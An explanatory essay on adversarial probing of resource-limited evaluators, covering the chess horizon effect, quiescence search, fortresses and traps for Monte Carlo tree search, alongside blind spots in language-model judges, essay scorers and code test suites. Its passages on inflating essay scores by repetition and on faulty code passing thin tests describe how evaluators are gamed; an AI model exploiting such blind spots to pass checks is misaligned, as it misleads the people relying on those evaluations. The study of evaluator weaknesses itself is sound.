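# Adversarial Probing of Resource-Limited AI Evaluators

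## What a resource-limited evaluator is and what counts as a blind spot

An evaluator is any system that assigns a value to a position, an answer or a piece of work. Examples include a chess program that scores a board, a language model that grades an essay, and a test suite that marks code as right or wrong. Every evaluator has a budget, which is the amount of computation it can use on one input. Engineers measure this budget in search depth, network layers, tokens or checks, depending on the system. When the budget runs out, the evaluator returns a value anyway. Adversarial probing means constructing inputs whose true value can be found only with more computation than the budget allows, then measuring how far off the returned value is.

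The budget takes a different form in each of these examples. The chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, then stops and estimates. Machine grading of essays dates to 1966, when Project Essay Grade predicted human raters' marks from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation (*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, 2025). Language models now often grade essays, and their budget is the text they may read and write before giving a mark. A test suite runs the submitted code on a finite list of inputs and checks the results, so its budget is the length of the list. Such tests treat the code as a black box, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on drawing many candidate solutions from one model, warns that they are less comprehensive than a proof checker and can pass wrong code or fail correct code.

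### A tree of two plies

The theory started with chess. A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen from a given position. The position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again until the game ends. One move by one player is a ply. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and 10^120 variations for a 40-move game. A machine that examined one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

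So the program has to stop searching at some depth, called its horizon. The value it gives a position at that depth, without looking further, is a static evaluation. In Shannon's illustrative formula, each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Each side also loses half a point for each pawn with a structural weakness and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The evaluation is the difference between the two sides' scores.

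Minimax is the rule that carries these estimates back from the horizon to the root. It assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, so the player at the root takes the maximum and the opponent takes the minimum. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, works through a tree of two plies with three moves for the first player and three replies to each, which gives nine positions to evaluate:

| First player's move | Static evaluations after the three replies | Value of the move (minimum) |
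|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The largest of the three minima is 2, so the program plays B and reports a value of 2. The 6 under move A does not affect the choice, because the opponent will not allow it.

Suppose that the position with the value 3 under B contains a threat that wins the first player's rook two plies later, whatever the first player does, so its true value is −2. The opponent will choose that position, which makes B worth −2, less than A or C. The program therefore chose the worst move even though eight of its nine static evaluations were correct.

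### What counts as a blind spot

Within its budget, an evaluator returns a value v(x) for an input x, whose true value is v\*(x). A blind spot is a class of inputs, describable in words, on which v(x) regularly differs from v\*(x) by more than a stated margin. In chess, the margin might be two pawns, or the difference between a win and a draw. For a test suite that returns only pass or fail, any disagreement exceeds the margin.

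The true value often cannot be determined in practice. Every chess position is in principle won, drawn or lost under perfect play, but Shannon called this an existence theorem because there is no practical method for finding out which. An essay may have no exact value. Testers therefore compare the evaluator with a reference that uses far more resources, such as a deeper search, a panel of experts or a longer test suite. The choice of reference matters because the comparison cannot reveal a blind spot that the evaluator and the reference share.

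The requirement that the class be describable comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which the classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest. A set of images does not qualify just because the classifier gets them all wrong. In the paper's example, a classifier is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people, and someone who collects only the 10% it gets wrong will falsely conclude that it fails on all such pictures. A description also lets a tester predict the next failure and a developer repair it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) contrasts "35% accuracy on tennis rackets without people", which a developer can act on, with "30% accuracy on these 20 images",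 which is much less informative.

If a judge gives the same essay a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, averaging several runs removes most of this random error, but it does not remove a blind spot. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A language-model judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three independent runs. The same judge flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

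A blind spot differs from general weakness. Shannon played a few games against a chess program that chose legal moves at random, and he usually checkmated it within four or five moves. Any sensible opponent can beat such a program in any way he likes, so it has no distinct blind spot. At the opposite extreme, Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect squares, deliberately mislabeling images with chosen combinations of features. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on images outside those combinations and close to 0% accurate on images within them.

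Real evaluators fall between the two, and an average alone does not show where. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) altered good answers in 22 named ways, such as swapping an entity, using a wrong unit or reversing a fact. Five judges then in common use missed the drop in quality in over half the cases on average. An average miss rate that high looks more like general weakness than a blind spot, but the named categories make it possible to tell where a judge is worse than its own average. The judge in *LitReview Arena* (2026), a study of machine-written literature reviews, showed some of both. This judge, a Qwen model, agreed moderately with experts on whether a draft covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.552) and struggled to separate sound analysis from plausible mistakes. It also had a describable failure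 in judging human-written drafts. Experts ranked these drafts first, but the judge's verdicts on overall usefulness gave them a rating of 310, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2.

### Four causes

It helps to sort blind spots by cause, because the cause largely decides whether a bigger budget will repair them.

An evaluator that searches to a fixed depth can miss what happens just beyond it. For example, if a chess search stops after White captures a queen but before Black recaptures, the value it returns is wrong by a whole queen. Shannon recognized this problem and wrote that static evaluation applies only to relatively quiet positions. He also noted that a fixed-depth program stops even when one side is in check. A related failure, the horizon effect, occurs when such a program gives up material to push an unavoidable loss beyond its search depth. Searching deeper fixes any particular case, but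 each additional move by both sides multiplies the work by about 1,000, and a tester can respond with a longer line.

*The budget goes to the wrong place.* Instead of searching every move to a small depth, a program can search a few promising moves much more deeply. *Which nodes to search?* (1997), lecture notes by the computer scientist David Eppstein at UC Irvine, objects that moves that look obviously bad are sometimes brilliant sacrifices, and a program that discards them will fall victim to one. Monte Carlo tree search takes the same risk because it concentrates on the lines that look promising so far and averages the results. Plaat describes this as deliberately missing moves, but adds that it still worked much better than minimax in Go. With either method, a refutation only three plies away, well within the program's reach, can receive almost none of the search. A larger budget helps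 to the extent that the program uses some of it on the neglected line.

*The evaluator misrepresents the input.* Some dermatologists draw on the skin beside a suspicious lesion before they photograph it. Plumb and colleagues cite skin cancer classifiers that came to rely on those pen marks, so they performed differently on images with and without them. Essay scorers can be misled by length in a similar way. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that early studies got higher scores from simple models by repeating sentences or whole paragraphs, and that more recent studies found the same problem in scorers built on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. More computation helps little in such a case, since the scorer would apply it to the same misleading feature.

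*Nobody checks the property.* The reply about the second floor is an example, because the judge never received the passages it needed to check the reply against. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges, whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold, on a set of claims with known labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, for which 0.5 is chance. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source, while the worst scored 0.775 with it, so within the range they tested, using a stronger judge did not make up for the missing source. Most of the paper's quantitative predictions from cybernetic theory failed, but this comparison depends on the dataset's labels, not on the theory.

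Code has the same problem. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) put model-written changes into open-source projects, reran the projects' own tests where it could, and then reviewed all 212 changes by hand. Some faulty changes were partial fixes, in which a bug needed repair at several places in a function and the model repaired only some of them. If no test exercises the remaining places, the suite passes the change. Adding tests helps only if they target the right errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites written by language models concentrate on the errors that language models make and miss human ones, such as integer overflows.

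These causes can overlap. The second-floor case could also count as misrepresentation, since a judge without the source arguably has a false picture of its input. The remedy is what matters in practice, and in that case it is to give the judge the source passages, not more time to examine the reply.

### Why a good average does not protect

An evaluator that is right 99.9% of the time sounds safe, and for one input drawn at random it is. The trouble starts when someone submits many inputs and needs only one mistake. If the evaluator misjudges each candidate independently with probability p, it judges all N of them correctly with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one error is

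1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.001, this comes to 63% when N = 1,000 and above 99% when N = 5,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), in which each query has its own probability of going wrong. The paper notes that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day.

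The general form also shows why blind spots are worse than evenly spread error. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates is in a blind spot and is certain to fool the evaluator, while the other 999 are safe. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one error is now 100%. Independence can also fail in the other direction. If the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same answer, 1,000 copies of that answer count as one try.

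Selection adds a second effect, because keeping the candidates with the best values keeps the overrated ones along with the good ones. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If a model writes a correct program half the time, about 1% of what passes is wrong. If it does so only one time in a hundred, about half of what passes is wrong, and drawing more samples does not change that share. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* when they took programs that had passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them on much longer suites. Weaker models had produced more of the false passes, and tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, as one would expect if the errors sit in blind spots. Minimax has a mild form of the same problem, since taking a maximum over noisy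 static evaluations favours those that are too high, though Plaat says that deeper search seldom makes results worse in practice.

An opponent in a game can seek out the situations a strategy handles badly. Shannon noted that someone who beats a deterministic program once can replay the same moves and win every time, and he proposed choosing randomly among nearly equal moves as a defence. Average results are therefore a poor measure of how a strategy fares against an opponent who has studied it. Game theorists measure this separately as exploitability, which is how much a best possible opponent gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play.

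The formula also applies to a tester who draws inputs at random. With an error rate of 0.001, a run of 1,000 random tests has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one needs about 3,000 tests. A tester who searches deliberately needs far fewer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. They trained a failure predictor on data from earlier versions of each agent, which failed more often, and then tested the finished agent on the starting conditions the predictor ranked most likely to cause failure. In the median case, the car failed after 5 episodes instead of about 1,000 with random testing, and the body after 33 instead of 110,000. This reduction depends on the finished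 agent failing in ways related to its predecessors' failures, because the predictor has no data on a weakness that none of them had.

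## The horizon effect in fixed-depth search

A tester who knows where a program stops searching can place a failure just past that point instead of running thousands of trials to find one. Chess players did this by hand against the home computers of the early 1980s. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why it works.

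Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the horizon effect and attributed it to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rule for stopping the search. Neither has to be faulty. The static evaluation may count the pieces correctly, but the program compares its options only by their static evaluations at the horizon, so an event even one ply later does not affect its choice.

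Chess programs of the time searched about five plies, and the best had hardly improved since 1968, when they played slightly below the median tournament player. Berliner took this lack of progress to mean that the design was near its limit. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), describes two forms of the horizon effect. In the negative form, which researchers had been reporting since 1952, a program delays a loss that will happen anyway. In the positive form, which they had largely overlooked, it takes a gain too early or counts one that will not last.

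### Delaying a loss

Suppose White is to move, material is level, and Black is attacking a white queen that cannot escape. The program searches three plies and counts material using Shannon's point values. White can either make a quiet move, which captures nothing and gives no check, or give check with a rook that Black must capture.

| White's first move | Ply 2 | Ply 3 | Value at depth 3 | Ply 4 | Value at depth 4 |
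|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Black takes the queen | Any move | −9 | Nothing left to take | −9 |
| Rook sacrifice | Black takes the rook | Any move | −5 | Black takes the queen | −14 |

At depth 3 the program scores the rook sacrifice at −5 and the quiet move at −9, so it sacrifices the rook. The true result of the sacrifice is −14, although every count in the table is correct for the position it describes. At depth 4 the program scores the sacrifice at −14 and makes the quiet move instead.

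After White loses the rook, the program searches again on White's next turn, finds the queen still under attack, and may sacrifice another piece to delay the capture again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

More generally, if White has k delaying sacrifices, each uses up two plies, so Black captures the queen at ply 2k + 2 and a search of depth d misses the capture if d ≤ 2k + 1. The program will choose this line if the sacrifices lose less than 9 points of material in total. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives an example based on a study by Kaindl, in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal and Black can push four pawns into its path, one after another. The bishop takes each pawn. After the loss of four pawns, the queen may still appear safe in an eight-ply search, and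 by the formula above the same could happen in a nine-ply search.

### Grabbing a gain too early

In one of Berliner's examples of the positive horizon effect, White wants to put a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it off at once by pushing a pawn, so a program that searches five plies rejects the immediate knight move. It then finds that it can exchange pawns, exchange rooks and play the knight move as the fifth ply. Black's pawn push would be the sixth, so the search stops before it and the static evaluation counts the knight as well placed. White loses no material, but it commits to a pawn exchange for an advantage that disappears on Black's next move.

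Sometimes the program takes a real gain but misses a larger one. Berliner shows a position in which White has a pawn close to promotion. If White pushes it immediately, Black has to give up a knight to stop it, and White must then force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White first makes two bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, the pawn can become a queen. With a three-ply search, the program pushes the pawn immediately because winning the knight falls within its horizon, while the promotion lies beyond it.

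Berliner thought the program made this error because it lacked the knowledge that a gain it has detected may be available later on better terms. He did not blame the search, since even a five-ply search would have missed the better plan. Human players have such knowledge in maxims, such as not opening a file (a column of the board) until one is ready to use it. Berliner considered that maxim very hard to program, because deciding when one is ready takes judgement that even good players sometimes get wrong.

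### Quiescence search and extensions

The standard fix is to stop searching only in quiet positions. When the main search reaches its horizon, the program starts a quiescence search. It first computes the static evaluation, which is the value the side to move can keep by declining to capture anything. It then tries each available capture, then the opponent's captures in the new position, and continues until neither side has a capture that improves its result. Minimax carries the final value back to the horizon, where it replaces the static evaluation. The search must end because each capture removes a piece and the board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

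This fixes the rook example without increasing the main search depth. After the sacrifice and White's move at ply 3, the static evaluation is −5 and it is Black's turn. Black can take the queen, which brings the value to −14, and White cannot recapture. Black prefers −14 to −5, so the sacrifice now scores −14. The quiet move scores −9, so the program correctly chooses it.

Captures are few, so this search takes little computation compared with another full ply. Some programs also search promotions, checks and replies to check. Some commercial programs skipped the search and calculated exchanges of pieces directly. Marsland wrote that the best form of quiescence search remained unclear, and that existing methods handled forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and threats of mate badly.

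Search extensions let the main search follow some lines deeper than others. A common rule adds one ply for every check. The rook sacrifice is a check, so the program follows that line to ply 4 and reaches the capture of the queen, even without quiescence search. Another rule, the singular extension of 1988, adds depth when one move is clearly better than every alternative, because the outcome then depends on that move alone. Both rules search forcing play more deeply, on the assumption that large changes in value occur there.

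### Threats built from quiet moves

A capture-only quiescence search fails when the decisive move is not a capture, as Berliner's best-known position shows. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, presents the position in modern notation. A letter and a number name a square, so c4 alone means a pawn moves to c4, and Bb3 means a bishop moves to b3. An x marks a capture, and three dots mark a move by Black.

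Black's pawn on b5 attacks a white bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats with 1.Bb3, Black traps it with 1...c4, and White gets at most a pawn for it. A three-ply search with quiescence evaluates this line correctly, because 1...c4 is the second ply and the quiescence search then includes the capture of the bishop.

The program then tries 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn with 1...dxe5. White then plays 2.Bb3, the third ply, and the main search stops. Quiescence search tries all of Black's captures and finds none that wins the bishop, because the move that traps it, 2...c4, is not a capture. The program scores the line as the loss of one pawn and plays 1.e5. White now loses both the pawn and the bishop. A turn later, the program may also give up a rook for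 a bishop with 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, because this again appears to save its own bishop.

Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program had a safeguard against this. Whenever it found a new best line, it searched that line two plies further to check whether the reason for preferring it still held. Here the extra plies include 2...c4 and expose the mistake. But Berliner pointed out that two extra plies can reveal only a threat one move away, and would miss a threat that takes two or more quiet moves to prepare.

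Berliner's own remedy was to apply the same rules in both searches, so that the program could not lose track of a threat when it moved from one to the other. To make this feasible, his program CAPS-II considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average, and regularly searched to ten plies. It solved some long tactical problems but missed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved. Berliner conceded that it did not play very good chess by the standards of the time.

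A 1922 study by Leonid Kubbel has a longer quiet build-up. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (2020), Friedel describes giving it to one of the best tabletop computers of 1983. White appears unable to stop a black pawn from becoming a queen. The solution begins with a knight sacrifice, 1.Nc6, and ends in checkmate on the eleventh ply, just after the pawn promotes. Three of White's moves are quiet, so neither capture-only quiescence search nor check extensions would follow the whole line.

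After about an hour and a half, the computer chose 1.Nc6. Friedel was impressed until a reader, Timm Deeg, moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the program had not calculated why the sacrifice worked. It chose the move because the sacrifice pushed Black's promotion past its search horizon. When the computer searched all night, it switched to 1.Kb5, which loses. A tester who checked only for the right move would have recorded a success, then concluded from the overnight run that more computation made the program worse. Deeg's variations could distinguish a calculated win from a horizon effect because they changed the reason for the move while leaving most of the position the same.

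### How people played against the horizon

Friedel also set traps. In one test position, White loses if he captures a black knight stuck in the corner on h1, because Black's king then reaches the centre and supports its pawns. Against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, Friedel left the knight alone and played 1.Kf3. Black had a simple win with 1...Ke5, but the computer's search found that White could then go back and take the knight. It instead gave up a pawn with 1...c4 to delay the capture beyond its search depth. Two moves later it gave up another pawn for the same reason, and the game was a draw.

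The trap depended on how far White's king was from the knight. If the king had stayed on g2, next to the knight, the search would have shown that the knight was lost in any case, and the computer would have ignored it and won. Friedel had to tune the threat to the machine's depth at a particular level setting, so that the loss fell at the edge of its search horizon.

Against stronger programs, people relied less on exact traps and more on types of position. In a closed position the two sides' pawns block each other and few captures are available, so a plan may take fifteen moves to produce anything that a material count would register. A program could not simply search that far. If each position has W legal moves, a full search to depth D ends in W^D positions. Alpha-beta pruning, a method that skips branches which cannot affect the result, reduces this to at best

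W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ round up and down. Marsland gives W as about 35 for chess. That makes roughly 105 million final positions at depth 10, 3.7 billion at depth 12 and 129 billion at depth 14.

Deep Fritz evaluated 3.5 million moves per second in 2002, according to Dawn's *Kramnik trounces Deep Fritz* (2002). If "moves" here means positions, those three searches would take about 30 seconds, 17 minutes and 10 hours at that speed. A program that also discards unpromising moves can search deeper, but it would have to search 30 plies to reach the end of a plan of fifteen moves by each side.

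Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played eight games against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. He was well placed to look for weaknesses because the programmers froze the code before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. Mueller (2002), annotating the first game for the chess company ChessBase, expected him to aim for closed positions. Kramnik drew game 1, won games 2 and 3, and drew game 4. Fritz won games 5 and 6, and the last two games were draws, making the final score 4–4.

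Kramnik's match against Fritz only partly supports the theory behind anti-computer play. ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match! Final Score* (2002) attributes Kramnik's two wins to simplified positions. In game 3, for example, he let Fritz damage his pawns in return for an exchange of queens, then slowly took control of the centre. But simplified positions have fewer legal moves, so the program can search them more deeply. This suggests that the losses came at least as much from Fritz's evaluation, which gave too little weight to small lasting advantages, as from the horizon.

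The closed position Mueller had expected came in game 7, in which neither side exchanged a pawn. The Chess Drum's *Kramnik-Deep Fritz match ends in 4-4 draw!* quotes Fritz programmer Frans Morsch as saying "This sort of position is our worst fear". Kramnik still failed to win it, and ChessBase's *News flash* (2002) reports that he ended up defending. Both of his losses came in tactical play, one through a blunder and the other after he sacrificed a knight to attack. By then the team behind Fritz, a ChessBase product, had adjusted the program's openings to keep the queens on the board. Eight games are too few to separate these effects from tiredness and nerves, and Kramnik resigned game 6 in a position he could have defended.

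### What more depth repairs

Berliner doubted that programs of the existing type could ever reach master level, but deeper search achieved much more than he expected. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, a program with special-purpose hardware, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the last programs to search selectively. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that depth more than makes up for a lack of knowledge.

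Brute-force search also solved one of Berliner's own examples. He had used an endgame in which most of the pawns block each other to argue that programs need a global strategy. White wins by walking the king around the pawns, but Berliner wrote that a five-ply search would put the king in the centre and then shuffle it about. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) asked participants in that year's world computer championship to try the position. All their programs solved it in three to twenty seconds.

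The position is unusually favourable to such a search. McCarthy estimated that capturing the decisive pawn takes at most ten moves, or 19 plies. Even with only five legal moves per turn, a plain search would have to examine 5^19, or about 19 trillion, lines. But hardly anything except the kings can move, so while the pawns stand still there are at most 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 combinations of the two kings' squares and the side to move. The programs recorded the positions they had already searched in a transposition table, so they did not have to search them again. When McCarthy added white pawns, which give White more possible moves, a machine called Bebe took longer with two extra pawns than with one.

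Modern engines also solve Pierre Nolot's eleven positions from real games almost instantly, though the set circulated online in 1994 as a challenge that chess computers could not meet. Friedel reports that any current program finds Kubbel's knight sacrifice in a second or two and then searches 30 to 40 plies deep. When he tried to reproduce the errors of 1983 for his readers, he could not make the website's engine play badly enough, even with a thousandth of a second per move.

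In practice, searching deeper comes close to removing the negative form of the horizon effect, partly because a player can make only so many delaying sacrifices. A chain of sacrifices hides the loss of a queen only if it gives up less than 9 points of material. Each sacrifice gives up at least a pawn, so White can make at most eight, and Black captures the queen by ply 18. A full search to that depth exposes every such chain. Checks and threats that give up no material can delay the loss further, but they do less harm. If the position allows such delays, a tester can still construct a line too long for any fixed depth.

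### Fortresses

Searching deeper helps when there is an event beyond the horizon to find, but a fortress contains no such event. In a fortress, the side with less material sets up a barrier that the opponent can never break, and holds the draw by moving a piece back and forth. Suppose Black is a bishop ahead but can make no progress. The evaluation function scores every position at the horizon at about three points in Black's favour, and minimax returns that score at depth 5, 20 or 60. Quiescence search does not change the score, because the position is already quiet.

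Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A search that begins when the count starts must therefore look 100 plies ahead to find that draw. The stronger side can restart the count by moving a pawn or giving up a piece, so even a search of that depth may not settle whether the position is drawn.

A 1912 problem by W. E. Rudolph shows how large the error can be. White gives up its remaining pieces to complete a wall of pawns. Black is then two rooks and a bishop ahead, or about 13 of Shannon's points, but cannot get through the wall, so the game is a draw. An evaluator that relies on material would overrate Black in the final position and reject the sacrifices that lead to it.

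Players have used the same idea in real games. In 2002 the grandmaster Ilya Smirin, playing White, appeared to be in trouble against the program HIARCS, which had two bishops and a king ready to invade. He let HIARCS have an advanced pawn that he could not easily attack, normally a serious concession, because the resulting pawn formation kept the black king out. HIARCS exchanged a pair of bishops and then moved its king and remaining bishop around to no effect until the game ended in a draw.

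Evidence about the strongest current engines is thinner. Friedel reports that a reader ran Deep Rybka 3, a leading engine of its day, on a drawing study by J. Hasek for 36 hours without a solution. He wrote in 2020 that the study was still a challenge for computers, but he was inviting readers to test newer engines and reported no results. A composition by Mark Liburkin often defeats engines for another reason. Its solution gives up a piece with no immediate gain, and engines tend to discard such moves early. An engine that reports a depth of 40 has not examined every line to that depth, so it can miss a refutation that is well within it. These are individual positions, and they do not show how often engines make such errors in play.

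Human judgement about fortresses can also be wrong. Chess players believed for more than a century that a knight could hold a draw against two bishops by forming a temporary fortress in one corner and then another. Endgame tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with a small number of pieces, showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. In a 1959 game, Norman Whitaker announced that he had reached a fortress with a rook against a queen, but tablebases show that his opponent had a forced win in 19 moves. Positions like Rudolph's have too many pieces for tablebases to check, so judging them still depends on an argument that no breakthrough exists.

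## Traps that sampling search misses

Monte Carlo tree search goes down the game tree thousands of times, mostly along lines that have gone well so far, so it can miss a forced loss only a few plies away. Around 2007, a program using this method became the first to play Go at master level on a small 9×9 board, and Go programs such as KataGo still use it. The method did much worse than minimax in chess, and researchers looked for the reason.

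### How UCT divides its visits

The most widely used version is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. Each visit starts at the root. At every position on the way down, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln n / n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of earlier visits that went through move a, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. The current position has had n visits, and n(a) of them continued with move a. The second term is a bonus for less-tried moves, which shrinks each time the program tries a and grows slowly while it tries other moves, so the program never permanently abandons a move. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. On the opponent's turn, the program subtracts the bonus and picks the move with the lowest value, because the opponent wants a low result.

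Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 0.4. Move A has 80 visits and an average of 0.10, while move B has 20 visits and an average of 0. Their bonuses are 0.096 and 0.192, so A scores 0.196 to B's 0.192 and gets the next visit. If A's average stays at 0.10, A gets six visits in a row before B gets one.

When a visit reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and estimates its value. The original method uses a playout, which means it plays random moves to the end of the game and takes the result. Other versions use a static evaluation or a neural network. The program then updates the average of every position it passed through. When the budget runs out, it plays the root move with the highest average.

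With unlimited visits, these averages converge to the minimax values because the stronger moves receive a growing share of them, but a real program has to choose a move long before the averages converge.

### Shallow traps in chess

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) attributes UCT's poor results in chess largely to traps. A player falls into a level-k trap by making a move that leaves the opponent with a forced win in k moves. In the paper's experiments, k counts both sides' moves, or plies. In a level-1 trap, the opponent can checkmate immediately. In a level-3 trap, the opponent makes a move and can then checkmate whatever the player replies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the mistake always finds a level-k trap.

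To see how common such traps are, the researchers took 200 games between grandmasters and generated another 200 in which each move was random with probability 1/3 and otherwise chosen using GNU Chess's evaluation function. They stopped each game at plies 15, 31, 47 and 63 and looked for traps, mostly up to level 5. At ply 47, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and up to 15% of the semi-random ones contained a trap.

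The 12% figure comes from 24 of 200 positions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. A position counts even if no strong player would consider the losing move, so the figure doesn't measure how often grandmasters blunder. A program has to rule out such moves by searching them. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that such early losses are very unlikely in Go, where a win depends on territory across the whole board rather than the fate of one piece, but they did not count traps in Go.

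They then compared the values that UCT gave to the trap move, to its own preferred move and to the move preferred by a seven-ply minimax search. Each row below is a single chess position:

| Trap in the position | UCT's preferred move | Minimax's preferred move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
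| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

Every trap move is a forced loss, with a true value of −1. UCT ranked the trap move below the other two in all four positions, so it would not have played it. But at level 5 the trap move scored only 0.010 below UCT's preferred move and 0.003 below minimax's choice, margins that a little sampling noise could reverse.

UCT may have missed the traps because it gave the trap move too few visits. To test this, the researchers started UCT from the position after the mistake, so that every visit went through the trap. At level 3 the value quickly fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, even after UCT had visited ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the win. UCT found some level-7 traps after visiting about five times as many positions as minimax, but missed them in several other runs.

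### Why the average hides a forced loss

Suppose that Black has 30 legal moves on each turn and that exactly one of them continues the forced mate, whatever White plays. A random line then reaches the mate with probability 1/30 in a level-1 trap, 1/900 in a level-3 trap and 1/27,000 in a level-5 trap. If all other lines average out to a draw, the trap position's average starts at about −0.033, −0.001 or −0.00004, respectively. Minimax gives it −1 in every case, because it scores the position by Black's best move on each turn.

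The selection rule can correct this by sending more of Black's visits to the winning move, but only once that move looks better than the other 29. For that, visits further down must first find Black's next winning move, and so on until the mate. Until then, the winning move gets about the same share of visits as any other, and the search shifts to any line that happens to score well. Ramanujan and colleagues found that nearly 70% of UCT's visits in a level-5 trap went deeper than five plies. In a level-7 trap, nearly 95% went deeper than seven, and some reached a depth of 20. The program searched far past the depth of the mate but along other lines, which is the reverse of the horizon effect.

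Finding the mate does not immediately correct the value either, because the earlier visits stay in the average. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculate how long this takes. If a position has had n visits with an average of Q, it needs

n (τ − Q) / (1 − τ)

further visits, all of them wins, before its average reaches a target τ. The same holds for losses with the signs reversed. After 10,000 visits with an average of 0, a position needs another 23,333 visits that all end in a loss before its average falls to −0.7.

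The same paper measures how much a bad start delays UCT on artificial game trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20 plies. Going left at the root wins if the first player also finds one later move. Going right loses, but the results below it are better on average, so it looks better after only a few samples. When both sides' winning plans were shallow, UCT settled on the winning move after 36 visits if its first samples favoured the left and after 148 if they favoured the right. When the opponent's plan was deep, the flaw in going right took longer to find, and these figures rose to 560 and 3,800 visits.

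In the worst case, the delay has no practical limit. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a chain of decisions in which a single player can stop or continue at each step. With 20 decisions, stopping immediately earns a reward of 0.95, and each later stop earns 0.05 less, down to 0 at the last decision. Continuing to the end earns 1. The first visits that continue all return less than 0.95, so continuing has a low average reward and the search rarely tries it.

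*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the original proofs and extends them to the selection rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go. With 20 decisions, equal weight on both moves and a bonus constant of 2, the paper's bound implies at least 2^256 visits, or about 10^77, before the search first reaches the end. A full binary tree of the same depth has about a million endpoints, which an exhaustive search can check easily. The bound does not cover programs that never revisit a finished line, which are easy to write.

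### Soft traps

Most bad moves in chess lose material or position without allowing a quick mate. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore extend the definition of a trap to include soft traps. A move leads into a soft trap if the opponent can then improve the evaluation in their own favor by at least a chosen amount Δ within k moves. If Δ is large enough, this is the same as a forced win.

In one chess example, Black starts in check. A two-ply search chooses to move the king into the corner, but White then pushes a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can delay with a bishop check and open an escape route for the rook, but White brings its own rook to the same rank, and Black can do no better than give up queen and rook for White's queen. An eight-ply search avoids this by answering the initial check with a pawn move.

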